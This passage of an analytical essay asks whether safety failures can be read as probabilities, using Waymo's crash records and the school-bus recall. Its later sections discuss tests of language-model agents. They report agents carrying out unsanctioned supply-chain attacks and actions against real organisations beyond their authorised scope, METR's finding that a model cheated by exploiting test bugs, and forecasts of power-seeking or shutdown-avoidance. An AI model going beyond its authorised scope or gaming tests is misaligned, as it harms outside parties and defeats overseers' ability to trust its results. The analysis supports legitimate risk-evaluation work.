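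To do this, engineers look for events that expose weaknesses, fix the weaknesses and add the events to a growing catalogue. They release the car when they are confident enough that the remaining risk is reasonable. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail, it may cost too much for engineers to find enough of the unknown hazardous ones to reach that confidence, even if they have fixed every hazard they know of. A 2019 revision added a section on monitoring cars after release, which at least gives engineers a chance to learn of scenarios they missed.

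The standard also needs a way to decide which scenarios count as known. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of automated methods for generating test scenarios, found no objective definition of a known scenario, because each manufacturer or testing body may have its own database. Uber's test drivers would have called jaywalkers a known scenario, while the engineers who wrote the path-prediction rules had treated them as if they were unknown. The review also found that no automated method covers the real world completely.

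A separate specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, followed in 2024. Engineers who use it still have to decide when they have looked hard enough for situations they haven't thought of. The Good-Turing estimate could help with that decision, since it falls as new types become rarer. To get the estimated chance of a new type below one in a million per encounter, a company would need a record of well over a million encounters, with hardly any types that appeared only once.

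In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) use a network to group motorway scenes into categories, partly because labels chosen by experts can't reveal a scenario that the labels don't describe. They then imagine one more category with a chosen probability, and simulate how many scenes a data set needs before it will almost certainly include every category. By a simpler calculation, a category that makes up one scene in 10,000 needs about 30,000 scenes for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With 100 such categories, a 95% chance of seeing them all would take about 76,000 scenes. The number of scenes needed depends heavily on the probability of the imaginary category, which the engineers have to choose themselves.

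In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticize industry standards for concentrating on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and for carrying over assumptions from cars with human drivers. A human driver deals with many situations that no engineer listed, and a company that removes the driver also removes the driver's responses to those situations.

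### Who lists the contexts in an STPA?

Hazard analysts who reject error rates face the same difficulty. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete. They have a good case for the commands themselves, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and if it gives the right one, only the timing or duration can be wrong. But an unsafe control action also includes a context, and people have to think of the contexts.

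An unsafe control action can cover situations that nobody listed if its context is broad enough. At every moment, there either is a pedestrian in the car's path or there isn't, so "The controller does not brake when a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path" applies to the woman in Tempe, although it doesn't mention crossings. The analyst would still have needed to think of the loss scenario in which the software loses track of someone because it doesn't predict that she will cross there. STPA encourages analysts to ask what could be wrong with the process model, so a good team might well have found this scenario, though that is easy to say after the crash.

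Analysts can make their lists more systematic. If they name five conditions with three possible values each, a computer can write out all 243 combinations, but none will include a sixth condition that nobody named. A few broad contexts can cover every situation, but designers learn more from many detailed ones, which leave gaps. Sorting encounters for the Good-Turing estimate involves the same trade-off.

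It's hard to find out how large the gaps are. Leveson's comparisons with official risk assessments show that STPA teams found dangers the assessors had missed, but not how many dangers both had missed. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that STPA depends heavily on experienced experts and that traditional methods limit what analysts consider by fixing the system's boundaries in advance. They used a language model to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and they merged these into 50 under human supervision.

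The long list included dangers that Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have anticipated, such as recommending trails in hazardous conditions. This supports their view that people could foresee many "unforeseeable" problems if they looked. The list doesn't show how many dangers are still missing, and the drop from 1,159 to 50 shows that a count means little on its own. Some of the 50, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are causes rather than hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense.

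One could estimate how many contexts nobody listed the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams analyse the same car separately. The first finds 40 relevant contexts and the second finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's contexts, so if the teams worked independently, its 30 are probably about half of all the relevant contexts. That puts the total at about 60. The teams found 50 between them, so they missed about 10.

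The estimate's weak point is that it assumes the teams' omissions are independent, and the errors of Knight and Leveson's programmers were not. Some contexts are probably harder to think of than others. If both teams list the obvious ones and overlook the same obscure ones, their lists will overlap a lot and the estimate of what they missed will be too low. Several teams with different backgrounds, perhaps including a few test drivers, would give a better estimate, but still not a precise one.

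Systems theorists can reply that a constraint doesn't need a complete list of contexts. "The car must brake when a pedestrian is in its path" applies wherever the pedestrian crosses, and designers can try to satisfy it without imagining every case. The car in Tempe had detected an object. If it had kept a record of the object's movements regardless of how it labeled the object, it could have predicted a collision without assuming anything about where people cross.

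Uber made that change after the crash. It also allowed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and removed the one-second delay before emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. Its engineers would have had to drive at 45 and count the false alarms to find out whether the new design would brake for shadows at that speed.

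## What do the records of driverless cars show?

Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, Waymo's cars run without a test driver. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without one by the end of June 2026. Few learned controllers have a public record nearly as long. This record can be used to argue for or against the no-probability position, because Waymo publishes its crash rates and federal regulators have separately investigated an error its cars kept making.

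### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation worked out how much driving it would take to show that a driverless car is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American average for human drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the car drives *n* miles without killing anyone, the calculation behind the rule of three gives

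$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

for 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Showing that a car is somewhat better than a human driver takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for an improvement of 20%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove such things by test driving alone before they put the cars on sale.

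Waymo has now driven 271 million miles with paying passengers. It would take about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than the American average. At that average, one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just be enough. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The average also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

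### Whether the old miles still count

Waymo also keeps changing the software. Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired programs would discard all the miles driven before each change, so no version would accumulate many miles. One release, discussed below, was in wide use for about two months in the autumn of 2025, when Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. If nobody died in those roughly 16 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 19 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, which is 17 times the human rate.

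Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that dividing them would leave too little statistical power, and that researchers who study automatic braking also combine systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far. Waymo acknowledges that the safety of a new release is a separate question, and relies on a review before each release to answer it.

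*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that needs fewer miles, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Normally engineers have to say how probable they consider every possible death rate, which hardly anybody can do honestly. In the conservative version, they make only one or two such statements, and the calculation assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits them.

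For example, the engineers might be 90% sure, before any road test, that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable reading puts that 90% at exactly a tenth. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where the car fails the standard but a clean record is still quite likely. Let θ be the 90%, *h* the human rate and ε a tenth of it. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are no worse than

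$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(h-\varepsilon)\,n}$$

The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 (90%) and need 19 to 1 (95%), which takes about 76 million miles. If they had started only 50% sure, they would have needed 300 million miles, and at 10%, more than 500 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) similarly finds that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

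The method makes its assumptions explicit but doesn't include a way to arrive at the 90%. Engineers would have to get it from the design, simulations and other tests, and Leveson would ask why that figure is any better than the ones in official risk assessments. The arithmetic also gets harder after a single death. A sceptic could then take the good 90% to mean a death rate of exactly zero, which the death would rule out, so the engineers also have to state the lowest rate they think possible.

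Engineers can reason about updates in a similar way. If they are 95% confident in the old version and 99% sure that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 94% confident in the new one. The doubts add up, so after ten such updates this minimum falls to 85%. Zhao, Robu and colleagues also fitted trends to the number of times human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars during 51 months of road testing, while Waymo kept updating the software. A trend uses data from the old versions to make a forecast for the next one. Both approaches depend on the next update being much like the earlier ones.

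### What Waymo has measured

Rarer outcomes need more miles, so Waymo's record is most informative about ordinary injuries. To get a human benchmark, Waymo's researchers take crashes from police reports and mileage from state records in the counties where the cars operate, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where the cars drive most. They count every crash of the relevant severity in which another road user or object touches a moving Waymo car (or one stopped in traffic), whoever was at fault. This gives the following results up to June 2026:

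| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the reductions Waymo reports. The intervals come from the standard formula for counts and don't include the uncertainty in the human benchmark.

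The weakest part of the benchmark is its estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human figure to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures include no such correction and show nearly the same reduction. Waymo also compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. It doesn't adjust for time of day either. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used a stricter benchmark, human drivers in recent-model cars, and found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

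Most of this research comes from Waymo, but peer-reviewed journals have published the methods and some of the results, and outsiders can check the crash counts against the reports that federal regulators require. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Their concern is reasonable for serious injuries, because one missing police report could change a count of three, but dozens of serious crashes would have to be missing to eliminate the difference between the cars and human drivers.

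The rates have also been steady. In December 2023, after 7.1 million miles, Waymo reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.78, a reduction of 85%, according to a copy of a Verge article at techyes.pages.dev (2023). That rate was based on three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2. The rate over the whole record is now 0.67, and the reduction is 82%. Waymo reported the same reduction in its update at 170 million miles, so the 100 million miles since then must have been about as safe. The human benchmark, the cities and the software have all changed since the first report. Even so, an analyst who had used the first result to predict the next 264 million miles would have done well.

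This is hard to reconcile with the strict conceptual claim that software has no failure rate in use. But crashes are not the same as unsafe control actions. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of them, are front-to-rear collisions, and presumably in many of them someone ran into a Waymo car from behind. A car can also give an unsafe command without crashing.

### Passing stopped school buses

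In the United States, drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove round the front of it, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It had only one incident on file, but it concluded that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and because of its talks with the company.

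The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), has cameras on its buses. Its letter to Waymo, which NHTSA published, lists 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The recordings run from 19 August to 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

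Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed on 10 December to recall the software in 3,067 cars. Waymo designs its cars to stay out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

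An analyst could write the unsafe control action as "The driving system provides the Proceed command while a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out." The hazard is that the car comes too close to a child. The system's error in determining that the car is in the way is a cause, so it belongs in a loss scenario. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) similarly defines the behaviour by what the bus and the car do, and leaves the causes for Waymo to explain.

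The feature that made the cars give way to buses worked as intended until another part of the software changed. Leveson and Thomas's flap signal is a similar case. An analyst might have found this scenario in advance by asking what would happen if the software wrongly registered the car as blocking a school bus, though that question is much easier to think of now.

The software release of 20 August probably doesn't explain every pass. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the Austin recordings start about a month before most cars had the new software. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine passes since May.

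### A rare mistake in a safe average

Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions, so it has added nothing to the crash rates in the table. But after two dozen passes without a collision, the chance of hitting somebody on the next one could still be as high as 12%.

Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still repeat a mistake that parents would find unacceptable. If the fault had continued and injured one child a year, the rate of injury crashes would barely have changed. The cars now drive about 200 million miles a year, so one more injury would raise the rate from 0.67 to just under 0.68 per million miles. If the injury were serious, the rate of serious crashes would rise by almost half, but it would still be 93% below the human benchmark.

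A more relevant number is the probability that a car passes a stopped bus when it meets one, the *P*(*U* | *C*) of the earlier formula. Estimating it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars meet. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, car by car, but the company has said publicly only that its cars handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The 12 citations in about seven weeks would come to one in 1,200 encounters if the cars had 2,000 encounters a week, or one in 3,000 if they had 5,000. The true frequency was probably higher, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

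Waymo also says that its cars are better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a school year. So the claim is true only if Waymo's cars account for more than about one in 190 of the city's encounters with stopped school buses. They may well do so, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

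A rate did help Waymo's engineers find the fault in October, when they investigated an increase in how often cars passed buses with the stop arm out. That rate measures one unsafe action in one context, which is much closer to what an STPA analyst cares about than a crash rate is. The engineers found the fault before anybody was hurt, but most of the fleet had already been running the faulty software for some weeks.

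### After the software fix

Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. Five of the 19 passes in Austin came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. They don't show that the fix failed, because the last of them was on 14 November, three days before the update reached the whole fleet.

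Later incidents show that the fix was incomplete. By late January 2026, the total in Austin had reached 23 or 24 passes. At the old rate, there would have been ten or eleven more passes in the about seven school weeks since the fix, but there were four or five. Chance alone would produce so few only 2 to 5% of the time, so the fix probably helped, unless the cars were meeting fewer buses.

One of the new incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January, before any other vehicle did. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were getting on. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

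For a hazard analyst, this is the same unsafe control action with a new loss scenario. In November, Waymo had removed one reason why a car might pass a stopped bus. To meet the constraint that a car must never do so, the engineers have to look for every such reason, including those that involve the remote assistant, who is as much a part of the control structure as the software. An error rate for the car's perception would not have included the assistant's mistake.

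The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating near its schools when children were travelling. That would have removed most of the dangerous context without anyone having to find the causes. According to CBS News, the district said that Waymo refused.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the fix. This could happen even if the rate per encounter had dropped sharply, because the period after the fix could be several times as long as the period before it, and the cars now drive about twice as far each week. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of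 incidents isn't public, so nobody outside can check.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At 2,000 encounters a week for about 20 school weeks, the rule of three would put the citation rate below one in 13,000 encounters, a large improvement on one in 1,200. This is encouraging, but someone might have made a similar calculation in the summer of 2025, shortly before the release of 20 August.

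### New cities and new roads

In June 2024, 96% of Waymo's driverless miles were in Phoenix and San Francisco. A Verge article copied at thevergetoday.pages.dev gives 855,000 miles for Los Angeles and only 14,000 for Austin. Nearly everything in the last three rows of this table therefore happened after Waymo had established its record elsewhere:

| City | Million miles to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
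|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The combined rate for Phoenix and San Francisco, 0.61, would have been about 15% too high as a forecast for Austin and roughly 30% too low for Los Angeles. Atlanta's rate comes from only seven crashes, so it fits almost any forecast. Assuming the same percentage reduction everywhere would have given a forecast of 0.36 for Los Angeles, less than half the actual rate. These forecasts are reconstructions and use some later miles from the first two cities, so they are less convincing than predictions published in advance. Still, none of them is wrong by close to a factor of ten. For injury crashes on city streets, Leveson's view that nobody can predict likelihood "with any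 accuracy" is too strong.

Waymo also chose these cities, and it decides when its cars are ready for each one. None of them gets much snow. The steady rates may partly reflect the company's skill at picking places where its cars will do well, and that skill would not help a regulator predict how the cars would do in Minneapolis in January.

Waymo's cars have had more trouble in conditions that the crash rates hardly cover. In May 2026, Waymo filed another recall because on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little to compare rates. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo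 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company recalled its software because cars might enter closed lanes and keep driving in them. Waymo reported no collisions from these events and was still working on a remedy.

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall for a fault in ordinary city driving. An officer directing traffic had signalled a car to stop, and it did. Something then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May 2026, so it falls within the 271.3 million miles and counts as one collision at most.

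## Can test results for language-model agents be read as failure probabilities?

Waymo's cars all do the same job, so last year's record is some guide to next year's. A language-model agent does whatever task someone types, with whatever software tools it has, and it may handle the same task differently on a second attempt because its outputs are partly random. Much of the public evidence about dangerous commands from such agents comes from tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published two sets of results in 2026 that look like failure rates.

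### 29% of what?

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on.) AISI wanted to know whether the agent would attack outsiders without authorisation. The instructions named the networks it was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and the agent seemed to have internet access, but other language models generated all the responses and it could not reach any real system.

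GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious kind of attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. For these tests, AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity.

Souly and colleagues don't state the total number of runs. They had 100 scenarios, set ten aside for closer study and ran each scenario five times, so the total was probably between 450 and 500. If those runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 25% to 33% for Astra and 4% to 9% for Sol. But five runs of the same scenario have a lot in common, and if they always ended the same way, Astra's interval would widen to about 21% to 39%.

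Even the wider interval covers only the chance variation from drawing these scenarios rather than others of the same kind. A language model wrote them, with guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. So 29.2% is an estimate of *P*(*U* | *C*), where the context *C* is something like "a very hard hacking exercise in which everything permitted has already failed, with the filters off". A rate for agents in use also requires *P*(*C*), which depends on the operational profile. Astra would attack an outsider in about 3 runs in 10,000 if one agent run in 1,000 were like this, and in about 3 in a million if only one in 100,000 were. Working filters would lower both figures by an amount the test didn't measure.

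The rate also depends on how long a run lasts. AISI stopped each run after at most 200 turns, and some agents were still stuck at an earlier stage of an attack when the run ended. Souly and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound for these scenarios. Astra may also have behaved differently because it sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation.

In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks by Astra in early testing, it carried out the most serious attack in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49.

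### Ten runs that were not independent

Two months earlier, AISI had seen similar behaviour on the real internet. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and the developers' filters off. In 10 of these attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm.

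Ten in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. No model has that rate, however, because it is an average over whichever models AISI happened to run most. Nine of the ten runs were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one was by Sol. The table sets the July runs beside the September ones, with intervals that treat every run as independent:

| Test | Model | Runs with unsanctioned attacks or actions | Rate | 95% interval |
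|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, simulated, main results | GPT-6 Astra | count not stated | 29.2% | 25–33% |
| September, simulated, main results | GPT-5.6 Sol | count not stated | 6.3% | 4–9% |
| September, ten most provocative scenarios | GPT-6 Astra | 26 of 50 | 52% | 37–66% |
| The same, with the scope made explicit | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 49 | 8% | 2–20% |
| July, real internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10–36% |
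| July, real internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| July, real internet | five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

The July runs were plainly not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind material that later agents found and reused. Nine runs that influenced each other count as fewer than nine independent observations, just as 3,000 frames of the same few pedestrians count as fewer than 3,000 encounters. Conditions also varied between runs. In some, AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, so the agent believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. OpenAI adds that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they could and could not use the open internet for.

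AISI gives no general rate and writes that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. Its explanation of why the internet was open is more useful to a hazard analyst. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The chemical company made the same mistake with its supposedly inert catalyst.

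Known incidents elsewhere don't supply a rate either. Help Net Security lists several from the same months, including a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another at the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. They show that such actions happen outside simulations, but calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

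### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite orders

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond what it is allowed to do when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

A customer choosing the better-behaved model would pick Astra based on OpenAI's figures but Sol based on AISI's. Both tests could be accurate for the scenarios they used. OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about and may have trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure, although the percentages alone can't show whether it did. AISI chose its ten most provocative scenarios for their effect on Astra, which would exaggerate Astra's rate in those ten. The other 90 weren't chosen that way, so this can't explain the main result.

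A change in ranking is a bigger problem for forecasters than a change in the overall level of scores. The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested kept nearly the same order on new pictures, but the order of these two agents didn't carry over from one test to the other.

OpenAI also ran a test closer to a sample of real use, simulating coding tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 flags for Sol. Astra's rate is therefore about one flag in 1,600 tasks, with a 95% interval from about one in 2,300 to one in 1,100.

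That is nearly 500 times lower than 29.2%, and it is the better guide for somebody at OpenAI who is about to give Astra another coding task. It counts a wider range of misbehaviour than AISI did, but only what the monitors flagged. The total also does not show that the mix of flags changed, with Astra getting more than Sol for searching for credentials. One in 1,600 is not rare at the scale on which companies use agents, since a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags.

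These conflicting rates support the conceptual version of the no-probability position more than Waymo's steady crash rates do. But one *D* is often preferable because it resembles what a particular user is going to do. Nobody can sensibly quote a failure rate for Astra without a user in mind.

### Eleven hours, or 270

The definition of a failure can change a result as much as the choice of tasks can. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure Sol's *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the horizon as the task length at which the model fails half the time.

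Sol cheated a lot. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, and it detected this more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It got three results, depending on how it scored those attempts:

| How METR scored detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
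| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same answers. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so another evaluator could find a different amount of cheating in the same model. The problem extends to other models and evaluators, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

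Each way of scoring suits a different question. Someone paying for working software should count a cheat as a failure, while someone worried about what Sol could achieve if it ignored the rules might count it as a success. A hazard analyst would probably treat the cheating itself as the unsafe control action ("the agent uses a forbidden method while working on a task"), and would then most want to know about runs in which Sol cheats and gets the right answer. None of the three time horizons measures how often that happens.

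Another AISI test shows the same ambiguity. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated attack on a company network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while Sol never completed it. A company that uses agents to probe its own defences would read GPT-6.2 Astra's result as no failures in 12 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. For the defenders of a similar network, each of those successes is a bad outcome. The test also departed from AISI's plan because a setup error gave both Astra models more initial access than intended.

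### Forecasting from a thousand questions to a hundred thousand

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, then release it to people who ask billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a larger scale from a test in which none occurred.

The method relies on the model's answers being partly random. Let *q*(*x*) again be the probability that the model misbehaves on input *x*. If engineers ask each question once, a question with a *q* of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless. If they ask it many times, or calculate the probability of a particular bad answer directly from the model, they can distinguish it from a question with a *q* of zero, so they learn much more from a clean test than that the model passed each question.

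Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions with the highest *q*. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *q* that only one question in *n* reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests a few possible shapes for the top end of such a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, under which

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

for constants *c* and *k*, which they estimate from the ten most dangerous questions in the test.

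Suppose the engineers test 1,000 questions. One in 100 has a *q* of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a *q* of at least 0.1%. The values of −ln *Q* are 9.2 and 6.9, so making *n* ten times as large multiplied −ln *Q* by three quarters. If the pattern continues, the next two values are 5.2 and 3.9. Turned back into probabilities, these are about 0.6% for the worst question in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. The engineers can now predict that if users ask 100,000 questions, at least one will probably be bad enough to work about one time in 50, although nothing nearly so bad turned up in the test. They can also estimate the chance that at least one of *n* answers will be harmful, which is

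$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - q(x_i)\bigr)$$

if each question gets one answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions meant to get Anthropic's models to explain how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those last two numbers describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the questions.

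That result is impressive for events that hadn't happened yet, and it counts against the claim that nobody can say anything about them. It is still far from the accuracy an aviation regulator would ask for. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because they needed to find out the true answer, and a deployment with billions of questions would require extrapolating much further.

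They also openly assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, and suggest that developers could draw the test questions from past use. But users find new purposes for a model, and people who want to misuse it change their questions when the first ones fail. The method therefore handles a change of scale, but not the changes described in the earlier sections on shifting inputs and unlisted situations.

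This forecasting method would also be hard to use on agents. Jones and colleagues forecast misaligned actions, such as a model's choosing to gain power or avoid being switched off, but they used two-option multiple-choice questions. They warn that a model's choices on these questions might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations. An agent's run can last hundreds of steps, and its outcome depends on what the tools return, so engineers can't calculate the outcome's probability in one pass and have to run the agent repeatedly. AISI ran each scenario five times. A scenario in which the agent attacks 5% of the time would show no attacks in five runs about three times in four, and finding one with a *q* of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of runs of that scenario.

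### What a hazard analyst does without the rate

STPA studies of learned controllers, such as those by Bowers and Thomas and by Qi and colleagues, have mostly not used likelihoods, and the Idaho engineers calculated them only for conventional software. Analysis without likelihoods also suits software built around a language model. For example, the premature email in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is an action in a context, and designers can prevent it without knowing how often it happens.

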